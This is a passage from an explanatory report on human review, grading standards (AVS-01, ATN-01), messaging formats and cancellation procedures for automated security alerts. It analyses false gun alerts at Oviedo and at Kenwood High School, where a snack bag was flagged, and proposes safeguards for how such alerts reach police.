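Jacobs reports that Seminole County's schools pay $250,000 for the service and that officials gave no figures on how many alerts had proved real. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the clarinet alert was a rare, hard case or a typical one.

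### Time, workload and doubt

ZeroEyes' *Amos P. Godby High School First in Nation to Deploy Three-Tier Security* (2026) advertises alerts to police "as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds from detection", including the human check. Howard's volunteers made their mistakes with no time limit, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that a reviewer in a hurry is more likely to adopt the machine's answer.

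A longer look is worthwhile only if it prevents enough mistakes. The earlier example assigned a cost of 4,000 units to delaying the response to a real gun by ten seconds and 1,000 to a needless armed response. At those costs, spending ten more seconds on every alert costs 1.9 × 4,000, or 7,600 units a week. If the extra time cuts the false alerts that reach police from 20 a week to two, it saves 18,000 units. If it cuts them only to 14, it saves 6,000, which is less than the delay costs the school. A supplier could test which result is more realistic by showing its reviewers the same pictures for five seconds and for 15.

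Giving every picture the same time limit is wasteful, because most false alerts are probably obvious within a second or two and a clear view of a rifle takes no longer to recognise. The extra seconds should go to pictures that are harder to judge.

A reviewer can also run short of time when alerts arrive together. Suppose a centre that serves many schools receives 60 alerts an hour at random moments, and each takes 20 seconds to check. A single reviewer is busy a third of the time, so one alert in three waits. If two reviewers share the queue, about one in 20 waits. London's officers have a much lighter load, averaging about ten alerts per deployment in 2026.

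Pressure to decide is also most harmful when reviewers have no way to express doubt. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, the people whom a label could sway towards declaring a match were those near "not sure". A screen that offers only "confirm" and "cancel" forces such people to choose, and the machine's answer is the most readily available guide.

The software should also be able to return an "unresolved" result, because people find it harder to overrule a wrong answer than to judge without one. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, people correctly judged 74% to 88% of matching pairs and 40% to 69% of non-matching pairs when the label read "unresolved". This accuracy is unimpressive, but it was generally higher than when the label gave the wrong answer.

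A "can't tell" answer is useful only if it triggers a next step. In a school, the system could show the following seconds of video, bring in a second reviewer, and ask a named member of staff to look at the corridor camera. The rules also need a deadline and a default action. Without a default, reviewers can use "can't tell" to leave difficult alerts unresolved. If nobody has settled the question after, say, 20 seconds, the police could receive the alert with the doubt stated in its first line.

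### A second reviewer

In theory, adding a second reviewer raises precision from 47% to about 98%. This assumes that each reviewer passes 95% of real alerts and 2% of false ones, and that the system forwards an alert only when both confirm it. The responder then receives 1.7 real alerts and 0.04 false ones each week.

That figure wrongly assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A clarinet held like a rifle fools the second reviewer for the same reason it fooled the first. If the second reviewer accepts half of the false alerts that got past the first, one false alert a week still gets through and precision is about 63%. If the second always agrees with the first, precision stays at 47%.

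The easiest way to keep the second reviewer's judgement independent is to hide the first reviewer's. Howard's volunteers followed a label just as readily when they thought it came from a human, so seeing a colleague's "confirmed" would probably have a similar effect. Both reviewers should open the alert at the same time, which also avoids doubling the delay.

Requiring both reviewers to agree lowers the share of real guns that get through review from 95% to 90%. For a weapon, it may be better to forward the alert if either reviewer is confident and use the second opinion to describe how uncertain the alert is. For a face match to a shoplifting list, where a missed match does little harm and a wrong one can humiliate a customer, both reviewers should have to agree.

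### The EU's two-person rule

For some face alerts, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will prohibit the organisation using the system from acting on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". They must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule covers only remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. It would apply to a shop that matches customers' faces against a list of banned people, provided that other laws allow the shop to do this, but not to a passport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport. It also doesn't cover gun detectors, number plate readers or door alarms, so it would not have applied in the clarinet case. It does not bind the police in London, because the UK is not in the EU.

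EU or national lawmakers can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where they consider it disproportionate. The police don't get this exemption automatically, but a member state can create it for some of the uses where a mistake is most serious. Separate rules restrict police use of live facial recognition in public places.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

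The Act requires two people to check a match separately, but it doesn't specify what each may see on the screen. Under its preamble, the two may include the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. Two employees might therefore technically comply by pressing "confirm" one after the other, even if both see the software's match and the second also sees the first's answer. A log that also recorded what each person could see when deciding would show whether the second check added anything.

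## How monitoring centres grade alarms for the police

Many shops, offices and homes send their alerts, which the security industry calls alarms, to a monitoring centre, a staffed site that receives signals from many customers. In the United States, a reviewer at the centre who thinks the police should know contacts an emergency centre, which also answers 911 calls. A dispatcher there decides whether to send officers and how soon.

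Most burglar alarms are false, often because an employee has mistyped a code or opened a door before switching the system off. A dispatcher who hears only "burglar alarm, 123 Main Street" can't tell a mistyped code from a break-in, or decide which of five such calls should get the only free car.

### Sending officers only to verified alarms

Some police forces send officers only when there is further evidence of a crime. Under Tucson Police Department's *6500 Alarm Response* (2001), as revised in 2009, call handlers in the Arizona city had to sort alarms into verified and non-verified. An alarm counted as verified if the monitoring company saw or heard evidence of a possible crime, or if a guard or keyholder at the scene confirmed one. An alarm also qualified if the system had tripped more than once and there had been two attempts to reach the customer. Officers generally went only to verified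 alarms, but the department announced both kinds over the police radio.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a force receives 1,000 burglar alarms a month, 20 of them real, and sends two officers to each for 20 minutes. This takes 667 officer-hours, 653 of them on false alarms. If the force requires verification, and 12 of the real alarms and 29 of the false ones pass, officers make 41 visits, which take 27 officer-hours. The share of visits made to real burglaries rises from 2% to 29%, but nobody goes to the other eight burglaries unless a free officer happens to hear the announcement.

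Tucson had a separate rule for bank robbery alarms because people's lives could be at risk. The dispatcher sent three units immediately, while a colleague phoned the bank. Even if the bank and the alarm company both said nothing was wrong, the dispatcher cancelled only one of the three units. The department needed this exception because "verified" describes only how good the evidence is and doesn't account for how much harm the event could do.

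### The five levels of AVS-01

The US standard ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 grades alarms on five levels instead of classing them only as verified or non-verified. The Monitoring Association, a trade body for monitoring centres, developed it with people from the police and emergency centres. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits voluntary standards, approved the latest revision in December 2024, according to The Monitoring Association's *TMA Standards*.

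The definitions below come from The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard*. The examples come from the draft revision, *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard*, which the association released for comment in May 2024.

| Level | Meaning | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call to the emergency centre | Someone on the customer's contact list says there is no emergency |
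| 1 | Call with little or no further information | A sensor has tripped and nothing else is known |
| 2 | Person present or "highly probable", intent unknown | Video shows a person whom nobody can identify |
| 3 | Confirmed threat to property | Broken glass or other damage to the building |
| 4 | Confirmed threat to life | A fight, or a weapon held in a threatening way |

### How an alarm moves up or down

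Under the draft, every burglar alarm starts at Level 1. If the customer cancels it or switches the system off before the centre has called, it drops to Level 0. Otherwise, the reviewer looks for signs of a person, which raise it to Level 2, and then for a threat to property or life.

At Levels 1 and 2, the reviewer tries several times to reach the customer before calling the emergency centre, and the customer's answers can change the level. At Level 3, the reviewer may skip these calls if local rules and the instructions for that customer allow it. At Level 4, the reviewer calls the emergency centre straight away.

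A customer's instructions alone can't raise an alarm's level. Otherwise, customers could ask for all their alarms to be treated as Level 4, and the levels would soon no longer distinguish between alarms.

An employee's valid code typed into the keypad lowers an alarm to Level 0, while an unauthorised code is evidence for Level 2. A burglar who has learned an employee's code could therefore prevent the call to the police. Talking to the person on site can expose an impostor. In one of the draft's sample records, a man answered the centre's call, gave the wrong passcode, hung up and walked into the warehouse.

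Software can also change an alarm's level without anyone reviewing the video. Level 2 applies if video analysis finds a high probability that someone is there. Radar, or a phone detected inside the building, can have the same effect. The draft also lets software confirm that no threat is present, which lowers the alarm to Level 0. This is more worrying because the software may have missed someone, so a centre should be reluctant to drop an alarm on that basis.

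The levels don't exactly match older police rules. An alarm that tripped twice could count as verified in Tucson, but repeated trips aren't among the draft's examples for Level 2. The list is open-ended, so centres might differ on whether to grade such an alarm Level 1 or Level 2.

### Two alarms at one shop

In this invented example, a hardware shop is closed for the night and its alarm system is on.

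| Time | What the centre learns | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 02:13:05 | The rear door opens and nobody enters a code | 1 |
| 02:13:25 | A camera clip shows a man in the stockroom | 2 |
| 02:14:10 | The owner looks at the clip and doesn't know him; the reviewer calls the emergency centre | 2 |
| 02:14:20 | While the call is connecting, live video shows the man smashing a display cabinet | 3 |

The owner's answer makes a burglary much more likely because it rules out an employee who came back for his keys. The alarm still stays at Level 2 because nobody has yet seen a threat to property. The reviewer is right to call then rather than wait for a higher level, and can report the smashed cabinet during the call. If the man then threatened a cleaner, the alarm would rise to Level 4.

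At 07:02:10 the next morning, a motion detector in the shop trips. An employee enters her own code 25 seconds later, before the reviewer has called anyone. The alarm drops to Level 0, and no one notifies the police.

If she had entered the code after the call, the reviewer would have had to contact the emergency centre again and try to cancel the response. Both AVS-01 and the association's newer standard for active threats require this, although the Kenwood High School case shows that a cancellation can fail to stop the police.

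### What the dispatcher hears

Before AVS-01, there was no unified standard for reporting burglar alarms to emergency centres by voice, according to The Monitoring Association's *TMA-AVS-01 Standard for Public Safety*. The draft requires the reviewer to begin the call by stating the company's name, whether the site is commercial or residential, and the alarm level with a short description. An example is "Commercial Intrusion Alarm Level 2 with confirmed Human Presence".

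The full list has 18 items. After the opening, the reviewer gives the remaining items only if the dispatcher asks and the information is available. These include the address, the sensor that tripped, any weapons or tools, sounds, the type of business, a callback number and whether anyone is on the way to the site. Officers who don't know the owner is coming could mistake the owner for the burglar.

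The draft's sample script shows that the level and the details can conflict. It includes "Level 2, unknown persons on premises", followed by lines stating that the person appears to have a firearm and that things are being "pounded and broken". Under the draft's definitions, sounds of destruction point to Level 3, and a firearm might justify Level 4. The lines may be separate illustrations, but a trainee who read them as one call would learn to understate the danger. A dispatcher who heard such a call should rely on the details rather than the level.

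### Certainty and seriousness in one number

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 depends on how sure the centre is that someone is there, while the steps from Level 2 to Level 4 depend mainly on how serious the event looks. The score therefore combines two different judgments, and The Monitoring Association describes it as an estimate of "the validity or potential threat level" of an alarm.

This is practical because a dispatcher has one queue of calls, and a single number is quick to say and easy to sort by. Certainty and seriousness also often rise together. For example, a reviewer who watches a man smash a cabinet can be sure he is there.

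The alarm level becomes misleading when an event is uncertain but could be very serious. Suppose two alarms arrive at once. In one, a reviewer sees a teenager breaking windows at an empty warehouse, which is Level 3. The other comes from a house where a family is asleep. It is graded Level 2 because the back door has opened, software reports a person in the kitchen, and nobody answers the phone.

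Suppose damage to the warehouse counts as 1 unit of harm and an injury to the family in the house counts as 100. A 95% chance of damage at the warehouse is then an expected harm of 0.95, and a 5% chance of an injury at the house is an expected harm of 5. A dispatcher who sorted by alarm level would still send the only free car to the warehouse.

The level also doesn't show how the centre knows what it reports. "Level 2" can mean that a reviewer saw a stranger or that software detected a person in a video nobody has watched. Adding the software's confidence score wouldn't solve this, because the score isn't necessarily a probability. A better description would be "person reported by software, not checked, family probably at home". It takes a few seconds to say and fits into the opening sentence the draft already requires.

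### The Automated Secure Alarm Protocol

Reading 18 items over the phone at five seconds each would take a minute and a half, and either the operator or the dispatcher could get a house number wrong. The Automated Secure Alarm Protocol (ASAP) lets the monitoring centre send the information as data. The Monitoring Association developed it with APCO, an association for emergency communications workers. The message travels through Nlets, a network that connects agencies in different US states, to the emergency centre's dispatch software, so the dispatcher doesn't have to type in the address.

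ASAP works only with emergency centres that take part, so monitoring centres must still be able to report alarms by phone. Sending an alarm electronically prevents typing errors, but it doesn't make the alarm more likely to be true or correct an old address in the customer's record.

On a phone call, the dispatcher can also ask, "Did you see him yourself?" An electronic message should include the answer from the start, along with the alarm level.

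### ATN-01, the standard for active threats

Phoning the customer first makes sense for most burglar alarms but takes too long in a shooting. Under the Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025), known as ATN-01, the reviewer calls the emergency centre before contacting the site. The association's *TMA Dispatch* (2025) dates the standard's release to September 2025.

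ATN-01 uses letters instead of numbers, with A as the most urgent:

| Group | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Active shooter, confirmed by a person or software | A sensor detects a gunshot and a reviewer confirms it |
| B | Weapon present, confirmed by a person | A reviewer sees someone holding a firearm |
| C | Weapon detected, not confirmed by a person | A scanner at an entrance detects a firearm |
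| D | Signs of a threat, not confirmed by a person | A lockdown alarm |
| E | No call to the emergency centre | Someone on the contact list says there is no emergency |

Groups B and C improve on AVS-01's Level 2 because they show the police whether a person has checked the software's finding. However, ATN-01 applies this distinction inconsistently. The heading for Group B requires confirmation by a person, but the instructions for processing the alarm accept confirmation by "humans or analytics", so software alone is enough.

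The wording for Group C is more dangerous. The instructions define it as a weapon that neither a person nor software has confirmed, but the sample phone call describes the threat as "Analytics Confirmed". An officer who hears "confirmed" could easily assume that somebody has looked at the picture. "Detected by software, not checked by a person" would be clearer.

An unchecked gun alert from a camera fits the definition of Group C but is not among its examples. This omission is important because there can be many such alerts. If the hypothetical school system reported all 102 of its weekly gun alerts as Group C, the police would get about 100 false calls a week.

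A "human confirmed" alarm can still be false. Even with the better of the two reviewers compared earlier, slightly more than half of that school system's Group B alarms would be false. The Oviedo alarm, in which reviewers confirmed a clarinet as a gun, would also have been in Group B.

ATN-01 sets no deadline for contacting the site after the first call, leaving the timing to the customer's instructions and the centre's policy. A school should ask for that contact within seconds, ideally from a second reviewer while the first reviewer is still talking to the dispatcher. A teacher in the corridor may be able to see that the object is a clarinet before the police arrive.

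### Records and self-checks

ATN-01 and the AVS-01 draft have almost the same rules on records. Centres must keep records for at least 12 months, including the information behind every decision to raise or lower an alarm's grade. If the decision involved analysing video or sound, the record must include enough detail to reconstruct what the software did, such as its version number. The centre must also keep the clip, data that explains the decision, or the reviewer's written description.

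A written description alone is weak evidence. One sample in the draft reports "a human form" in a front office and adds that the picture was very poor. If the owner later says it was a coat stand, nobody can tell from the description whether that is true.

A centre must examine a random sample of its own alarms at least every 90 days. The AVS-01 draft sets a target sample of 10%, with a minimum of 50 alarms and a maximum of 200. The centre checks whether the records are complete, whether staff followed the steps and whether they chose the right level. If any of the three results falls below 80%, the centre must retrain staff, adjust the software or deal with the cause another way.

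A centre can therefore get one level in five wrong and still pass. Small samples make the test even easier to pass, because a centre that gets only 75% of its levels right has about a one in four chance of reaching 80% in a sample of 50. ATN-01 allows samples as small as five alarms, so a centre could misjudge one active threat out of five without having to change anything.

The check also compares each level only with the information available at the time, so a centre could get a perfect result even if the police found nothing at most of the addresses it sent them to.

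### Who uses the levels

The Monitoring Association lists nine certified companies, including ADT, Brinks Home and SimpliSafe. To qualify, Brinks Home changed its software, trained its staff, set up quality checks and passed an audit by the testing company UL, according to the association's *TMA CEO Presents on Standards, ASAP, and Emerging Trends*. Some of the nine are large national firms, so they may handle a substantial share of US alarms.

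The list covers only the companies that report alarms, so it doesn't show how many emergency centres record the level or how many police forces use it to decide where to send officers. If a dispatcher hears "Level 3" and types only "burglar alarm", the level the monitoring centre assigned is lost.

In a resolution, the International Association of Chiefs of Police has encouraged emergency centres run by police forces to use AVS-01. Its support has some value as evidence, since its members would have to act on the levels. But two groups that campaign on alarm response, including the Security Industry Alarm Coalition, wrote and submitted the resolution, which is an endorsement rather than a test of the standard.

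The association says that AVS-01 improves officers' safety and the chances of catching burglars, but its page on the standard gives no arrest rates, response times or counts of needless police visits. Even figures for each level wouldn't show whether the standard has these effects. Police would probably make more arrests at Level 3 than at Level 1 even if nobody told them the level, because a burglar is more likely to be in the building at Level 3.

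A fairer test would compare a force's results before and after it began using the levels, preferably alongside a similar force that didn't. The force in the invented example reached 12 of 20 burglaries when it responded only to verified alarms. Grading would be worthwhile for that force if officers reached more of the other eight without again spending about 650 hours a month on false alarms.

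## How alerts are passed on, updated and cancelled

AVS-01 requires a monitoring centre to cancel a mistaken report, but this helps only if the police heard about the alarm from that centre. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, reviewers cancelled a gun alert before anyone had asked for officers, but about 11 minutes later the principal reported the same alert by another route.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

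Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school after football practice and had a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun, and someone at the company looked at the image before the school system did. The company said that the image closely resembled a gun and that it "verified and forwarded" the alert within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

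The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education later found that 15 people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a Safe Schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
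| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Officers approached with guns drawn. Body camera footage shows them handcuffing and searching the students, according to WMAR-2 News. They found no gun.

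One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police, and ten people in the police department had received the original alert. The department therefore had the correct information 17 minutes before its first officer reached the school. But those ten people had no reason to contact the precinct unless they knew someone had just called it about Kenwood.

### What the inspector general found

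The cancellation arrived as a separate text message. The principal had opened the alert's text, followed its link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone enlarging the image on a phone could miss the cancellation.

The principal told investigators about watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who said that officers had cleared the school grounds. The principal noticed the cancellation only after that. The safety staff had already dealt with the alert and could have said so if they had answered.

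School officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the officials had no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify this. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, says that this principal had no Omnilert training. It also says that the principal's message to the resource officer described the object as something that "might not" be a weapon. If so, that doubt had been lost by the time officers set out to find a person "with a weapon".

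The inspector general made three recommendations. The school system should review how many people receive alerts. Staff should view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of in text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. School executives and county police should train together on the alert procedures twice a year.

The school system said that it would adopt the recommendations and that the report "affirms" its own review. It retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Principals who are worried about an alert must now contact one of two executive directors, and the police agreed to remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

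These changes deal with the text message and the principal's decision. They do less about another finding reported by WMAR-2 News, that the school system loses control of the alert notifications once the police are involved. Correcting an alert in an app doesn't correct what a user has already told a precinct by phone.

### What the lawsuit alleges

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal and police officers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026). No court has ruled on their claims.

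The complaint says that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. It also says that, more than ten minutes after the cancellation, the principal opened the original alert, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the resource officer. The resource officer allegedly forwarded the image to the police, who sent officers at 7:21 p.m.

Even if the alert did carry a 90% rating, nobody should have relied on it after 7:06, because by then three people had looked at the picture and decided there was no gun. A screenshot that showed the score without their decision would have given the police only the weaker evidence.

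The students' lawyers say that the image should have stopped the response. According to Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, one of the lawyers, Len Kamdang, said that every officer had been given pictures in which a student was holding chips. WMAR-2 News reports the allegation that officers didn't review the picture before drawing their guns. But someone who has just heard "person with a weapon" may see a gun in the same picture, as Omnilert's reviewer apparently did.

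The accounts also differ on what the principal knew. According to WMAR-2 News, the lawsuit alleges that the principal "overrode" the cancellation. School officials say the principal didn't know about it. In a future case, a principal could overlook a cancellation or see it and disagree, so schools need to make cancellations harder to miss and have a rule about who can reverse a reviewer's decision.

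Omnilert apologised to the students for what they went through. It said that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit. Omnilert's statement and the principal's account could both be true, because people may not have read the text sent to the 15 phones.

Omnilert also pointed out that the inspector general found no bias in its software. Allen's grandfather asks whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white. The inspector general's finding doesn't answer that, because people can still be biased in how they act on an unbiased detector's alerts.

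According to the lawsuit, one officer afterwards thanked the students for not running and said it "would have been a real problem" if they had. The remark suggests that the false alert could easily have led to a shooting.

### One record, with its status on the picture

Because the alert and its cancellation were separate texts, the first text still looked like a live warning after 7:06. A better message would contain only a line such as "Possible gun reported at Kenwood High School: open for current status" and a link to a single shared record, with no picture. When a reviewer cancelled the alert, the record would change for everyone.

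A link alone isn't enough, because the principal at Kenwood did follow one. The linked page has to show the latest decision first and keep updating while it is open. If the phone loses its connection, the page should show when it last checked, for example "status at 7:05 p.m., may be out of date". Otherwise, an old "awaiting review" looks the same as a current one.

The status also has to stay visible when the viewer zooms in. A band reading "CANCELLED 7:06 p.m.: snack bag, no police needed" could stay fixed at the top of the screen. The box around the object should also be labelled "cancelled", so that the word appears in a close-up of the student's hand. Both marks can leave the object uncovered, since a second reviewer may still want to examine it.

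### Who receives an alert and who can call the police

Three people reviewed the Kenwood alert, but 15 received it. Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone will miss the cancellation and call the police.

The hypothetical school system with 102 alerts a week shows how this risk adds up. Its better reviewer cancels about 98 of them. If each alert goes to 15 people, they receive a total of 1,470 cancellations a week. If recipients overlook a cancellation and call the police once in 10,000 times, police will be sent to about eight cancelled alerts a year. With three recipients per alert, the number drops to between one and two.

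People who receive alerts only "for awareness" could get a summary the next morning, or an immediate message only when a reviewer confirms an alert. Someone at each school should stay on the list, though, because a principal may know that the football team is waiting outside or that the drama club is using a toy gun. Reviewers should have one named contact to ask at each school, and a different one for evenings.

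The school system also has to decide who can request police based on an automated alert. Baltimore County had already made its safety department responsible for these requests, but the principal could still reach the police through the resource officer. The rule therefore also has to apply to whoever receives the request. A resource officer who gets a camera alert from a principal should contact the safety department before calling a precinct.

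The rule must not cover people who see a gun themselves, because they have new evidence, unlike someone who has only looked at the alert's picture. A teacher who sees a student holding a gun in the corridor should call 911 without asking permission, even if the safety department has just cancelled an alert from that corridor.

Reviewers can also be wrong. The reviewer in an earlier example dismissed one real gun in ten, so a principal who disagrees with a cancellation needs a quick way to challenge it. A "reopen" button could send the picture to a second reviewer with the principal's reason, such as "I know this student and that isn't a phone". Everyone who received the cancellation would see that the alert was open again. Other people could then check the principal's decision, which they couldn't do if the principal overrode the cancellation privately.

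### Update, cancel and acknowledge

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is an open format for emergency messages, published by the standards body OASIS. Public authorities use it for warnings about floods, storms and other dangers. Its 2010 version, CAP 1.2, has a message type for each step that an alert about a suspected gun might need.

Every CAP message carries an identifier, a sender and the time it was sent. An "Alert" is the first message in a series. An "Update" replaces an earlier message, a "Cancel" withdraws one, an "Ack" confirms that a recipient has received and accepted one, and an "Error" rejects one. Each follow-up includes a reference to the earlier message, so the receiving software can connect the two even if other alerts arrive in between.

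An invented alert like the one at Kenwood might produce this series:

| Time | Type | Refers to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04:00 | Alert 1 | – | Possible gun at the north entrance; not reviewed |
| 7:04:40 | Update 2 | Alert 1 | Possible gun at the north entrance; clip added; reviewer looking |
| 7:06:00 | Cancel 3 | Update 2 | Snack bag; no response needed |
| 7:06:20 | Ack 4 | Cancel 3 | Principal has received and accepted the cancellation |

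Update 2 repeats the location because it replaces Alert 1 entirely. If the sender left the location out, a phone that displayed only the latest message would no longer show where the suspected gun was.

CAP also has separate fields for how severe an event would be and how certain it is, which AVS-01 combines in one level. An unreviewed gun alert could be marked "Extreme" in severity but only "Possible" in certainty, which means a probability of about 50% or less. A dispatcher could then see that the event would be very serious but probably isn't happening.

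Integrators can misread the format's "status" field. It shows whether a message is real, with values such as "Actual", "Exercise" and "Test", not whether the alert is open or cancelled. A genuine cancellation has the status "Actual", so a screen that printed this word next to the picture of a snack bag could make a cancelled alert look confirmed.

CAP defines acknowledgements but doesn't require recipients to send them. A school system would have to add that rule and decide what counts as an acknowledgement. A phone can send one automatically when a message arrives, even if the phone is in a locker, so a person should have to press a button to acknowledge that a gun alert has been cancelled.

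Asking all 15 recipients to do this for every cancelled alert would produce 1,470 button presses a week in the hypothetical school system, and people would soon press without reading. Asking only those who have opened the alert would be better. The system could phone any of them who haven't responded within a minute. At Kenwood, there was time for several calls between the cancellation and the principal's report. Anyone who first opens the alert after the cancellation would see the new status in the shared record.

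A false missile warning in Hawaii shows why a cancellation has to reach people as well as machines. On 13 January 2018, a state employee sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, the state cancelled the warning about five minutes later. The cancellation stopped equipment from sending the warning to more phones, but it didn't notify anyone who had already received it. A correction reached the public 38 minutes after the warning.

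### When someone forwards a screenshot

The alert system can't update or withdraw a screenshot of an alert. Whether or not the Kenwood principal sent one, a worried person might well do so, and each of these designs should work when that happens.

| Design | Effect on a forwarded screenshot |
|---|---|
| One live record | None: the copy doesn't change when the record does |
| Status on the picture | A copy made after the cancellation shows it, unless someone crops it out; an earlier copy shows "awaiting review" |
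| Link to the current status | None, unless the picture includes a code that the recipient can look up |
| Acknowledged cancellation | The sender learns of the cancellation and can warn the person who got the copy, who receives nothing from the system |
| Named authority to request police | The recipient knows that a picture from anyone else isn't a request for police |
| Fewer recipients | Fewer people have a picture to forward, but a copy already sent is unaffected |
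| Status check before police respond | Reveals the cancellation, however the picture reached the police |

If the principal did take a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, it would have shown any status displayed on the picture. Adding a status would cost little and have a good chance of preventing the same mistake. It would not have helped with a screenshot taken at 7:05, when the status was still "awaiting review". For that case, the picture should also include an alert number, the words "check status before acting" and a phone number that someone answers at all hours.

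Marking copies of an alert is more useful than trying to prevent them. The app could block screenshots, but someone could still photograph the screen with a second phone, and blocking would make it harder to give officers a picture of a real gunman.

The status check is the most dependable protection because it comes after every forwarded text and phone call. It also works if the principal describes the picture over the phone without sending it. The person who takes the call would need access to the alert record, or software that finds the record by address. When the resource officer called about Kenwood at 7:17, the precinct's screen could have shown "camera alert at this school at 7:04, cancelled at 7:06 by school safety". The record should appear automatically, because a busy officer will sometimes forget to search for it.

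A check installed only at the county's emergency centre would have missed the Kenwood call, which went to a local precinct. The check has to be available wherever people can ask for officers, or the precinct has to pass such requests to the emergency centre.

### What hospitals and dispatchers have learned about handovers

People will pass on alerts by voice even when there is a good record. Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift, and researchers have tested whether giving the handover a fixed structure helps.

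The best-known test is of I-PASS, a handover method for hospital doctors. The doctor going off duty describes how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and explains what might go wrong. The incoming doctor repeats back the main points. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after doctors began using the method. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and harm from preventable errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken handovers took no longer than before.

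The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old methods, so something other than the programme could have contributed to the improvement. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients or the record-keeping less likely. The programme also included training and observation of the doctors' handovers, so nobody can tell from the results how much the structure achieved alone. Errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals.

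Other results are weaker. Müller and colleagues (2018) reviewed 11 studies of SBAR, a simpler structure (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), and found statistically significant improvements in eight of 26 patient outcomes. In a small study of ambulance crews, Talbot and Bleetman (2007) found that hospital staff retained about 57% of the information from ordinary spoken handovers but about 49% when crews used a fixed structure, which suggests that a checklist can lead someone to recite more facts than the listener can take in.

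Having the listener repeat the message has more direct support. Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) studied 822 phone calls in which laboratory staff gave out test results and asked the recipient to read them back. The read-backs exposed 29 errors (3.5% of calls), which the callers could then correct. Reading back catches a misheard message, but not a false one that was heard correctly. If the resource officer had said "person with a weapon" and the precinct had read it back correctly, the Kenwood response would have been the same.

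What officers hear before they arrive can strongly affect whether they shoot. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Taylor (2020) put 306 police officers in a firearms simulator. In one scenario, a man pulled a phone from his pocket. When the dispatcher had not mentioned an object, 28% of officers shot him. That rose to 62% when the dispatcher had said he seemed to be holding a gun, and fell to 6% when the dispatcher had said he was holding a phone. A simulator poses no real danger, so the percentages may differ on the street.

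In Cleveland in 2014, a 911 caller said that a gun in a park was "probably fake" and that the person holding it was probably a juvenile. The call taker didn't pass on either remark. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a toy gun, within seconds of arriving.

A spoken handover of a camera alert should therefore be short and state what is uncertain. Four items would be enough: who or what reported the gun, when, whether a person has checked the report, and its current status. In the Kenwood case, the caller might have said, "Camera software reported a possible gun at 7:04. School safety checked it and cancelled it at 7:06. Nobody has reported seeing a gun in person." The listener would then repeat the status, which would probably end the call.

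A principal who had overlooked the cancellation couldn't have given the alert's status, but a form with a field for it would at least have made the missing information obvious to the resource officer. When the status is unknown, someone should check the record rather than guess.

No study cited here tested these methods on automated security alerts. Doctors hand over patients every day and can practise, while a principal may report a suspected gun once in a career. The person who takes the call handles emergencies more often, which is an argument for putting the four questions on that person's screen.

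### Does checking delay the response to a real gun?

Omnilert's statement describes missing a real gun as "the worst possible outcome", and each extra check gives a gunman more time. Maryland also aims for speed and is conducting a two-year study of how schools can detect weapons and report them rapidly to police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025).

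At Kenwood, however, the review was finished long before anyone asked for officers, and reading its result would have taken a few seconds. In the invented example from the section on confidence scores, a ten-second delay in responding to a real gun cost 4,000 units, a needless armed response cost 1,000, and the chance of a gun after a reviewer had seen none was about 0.5%. On those rough figures, checking the status of such an alert for ten seconds costs 0.005 × 4,000, or 20 units on average. Sending armed police without checking costs 0.995 × 1,000, or 995 units on average, in needless responses. The check is worthwhile if it prevents more than about one in 50 of those responses.

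The objection is much stronger when nobody has reviewed the alert yet, but the police don't have to wait for the review to finish. A dispatcher can send cars towards the school and describe the report as unconfirmed while a reviewer looks at the video. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, three times as long as the original review. If the reviewer cancels the alert during the drive, the dispatcher can recall the officers and have them confirm by radio that they heard.

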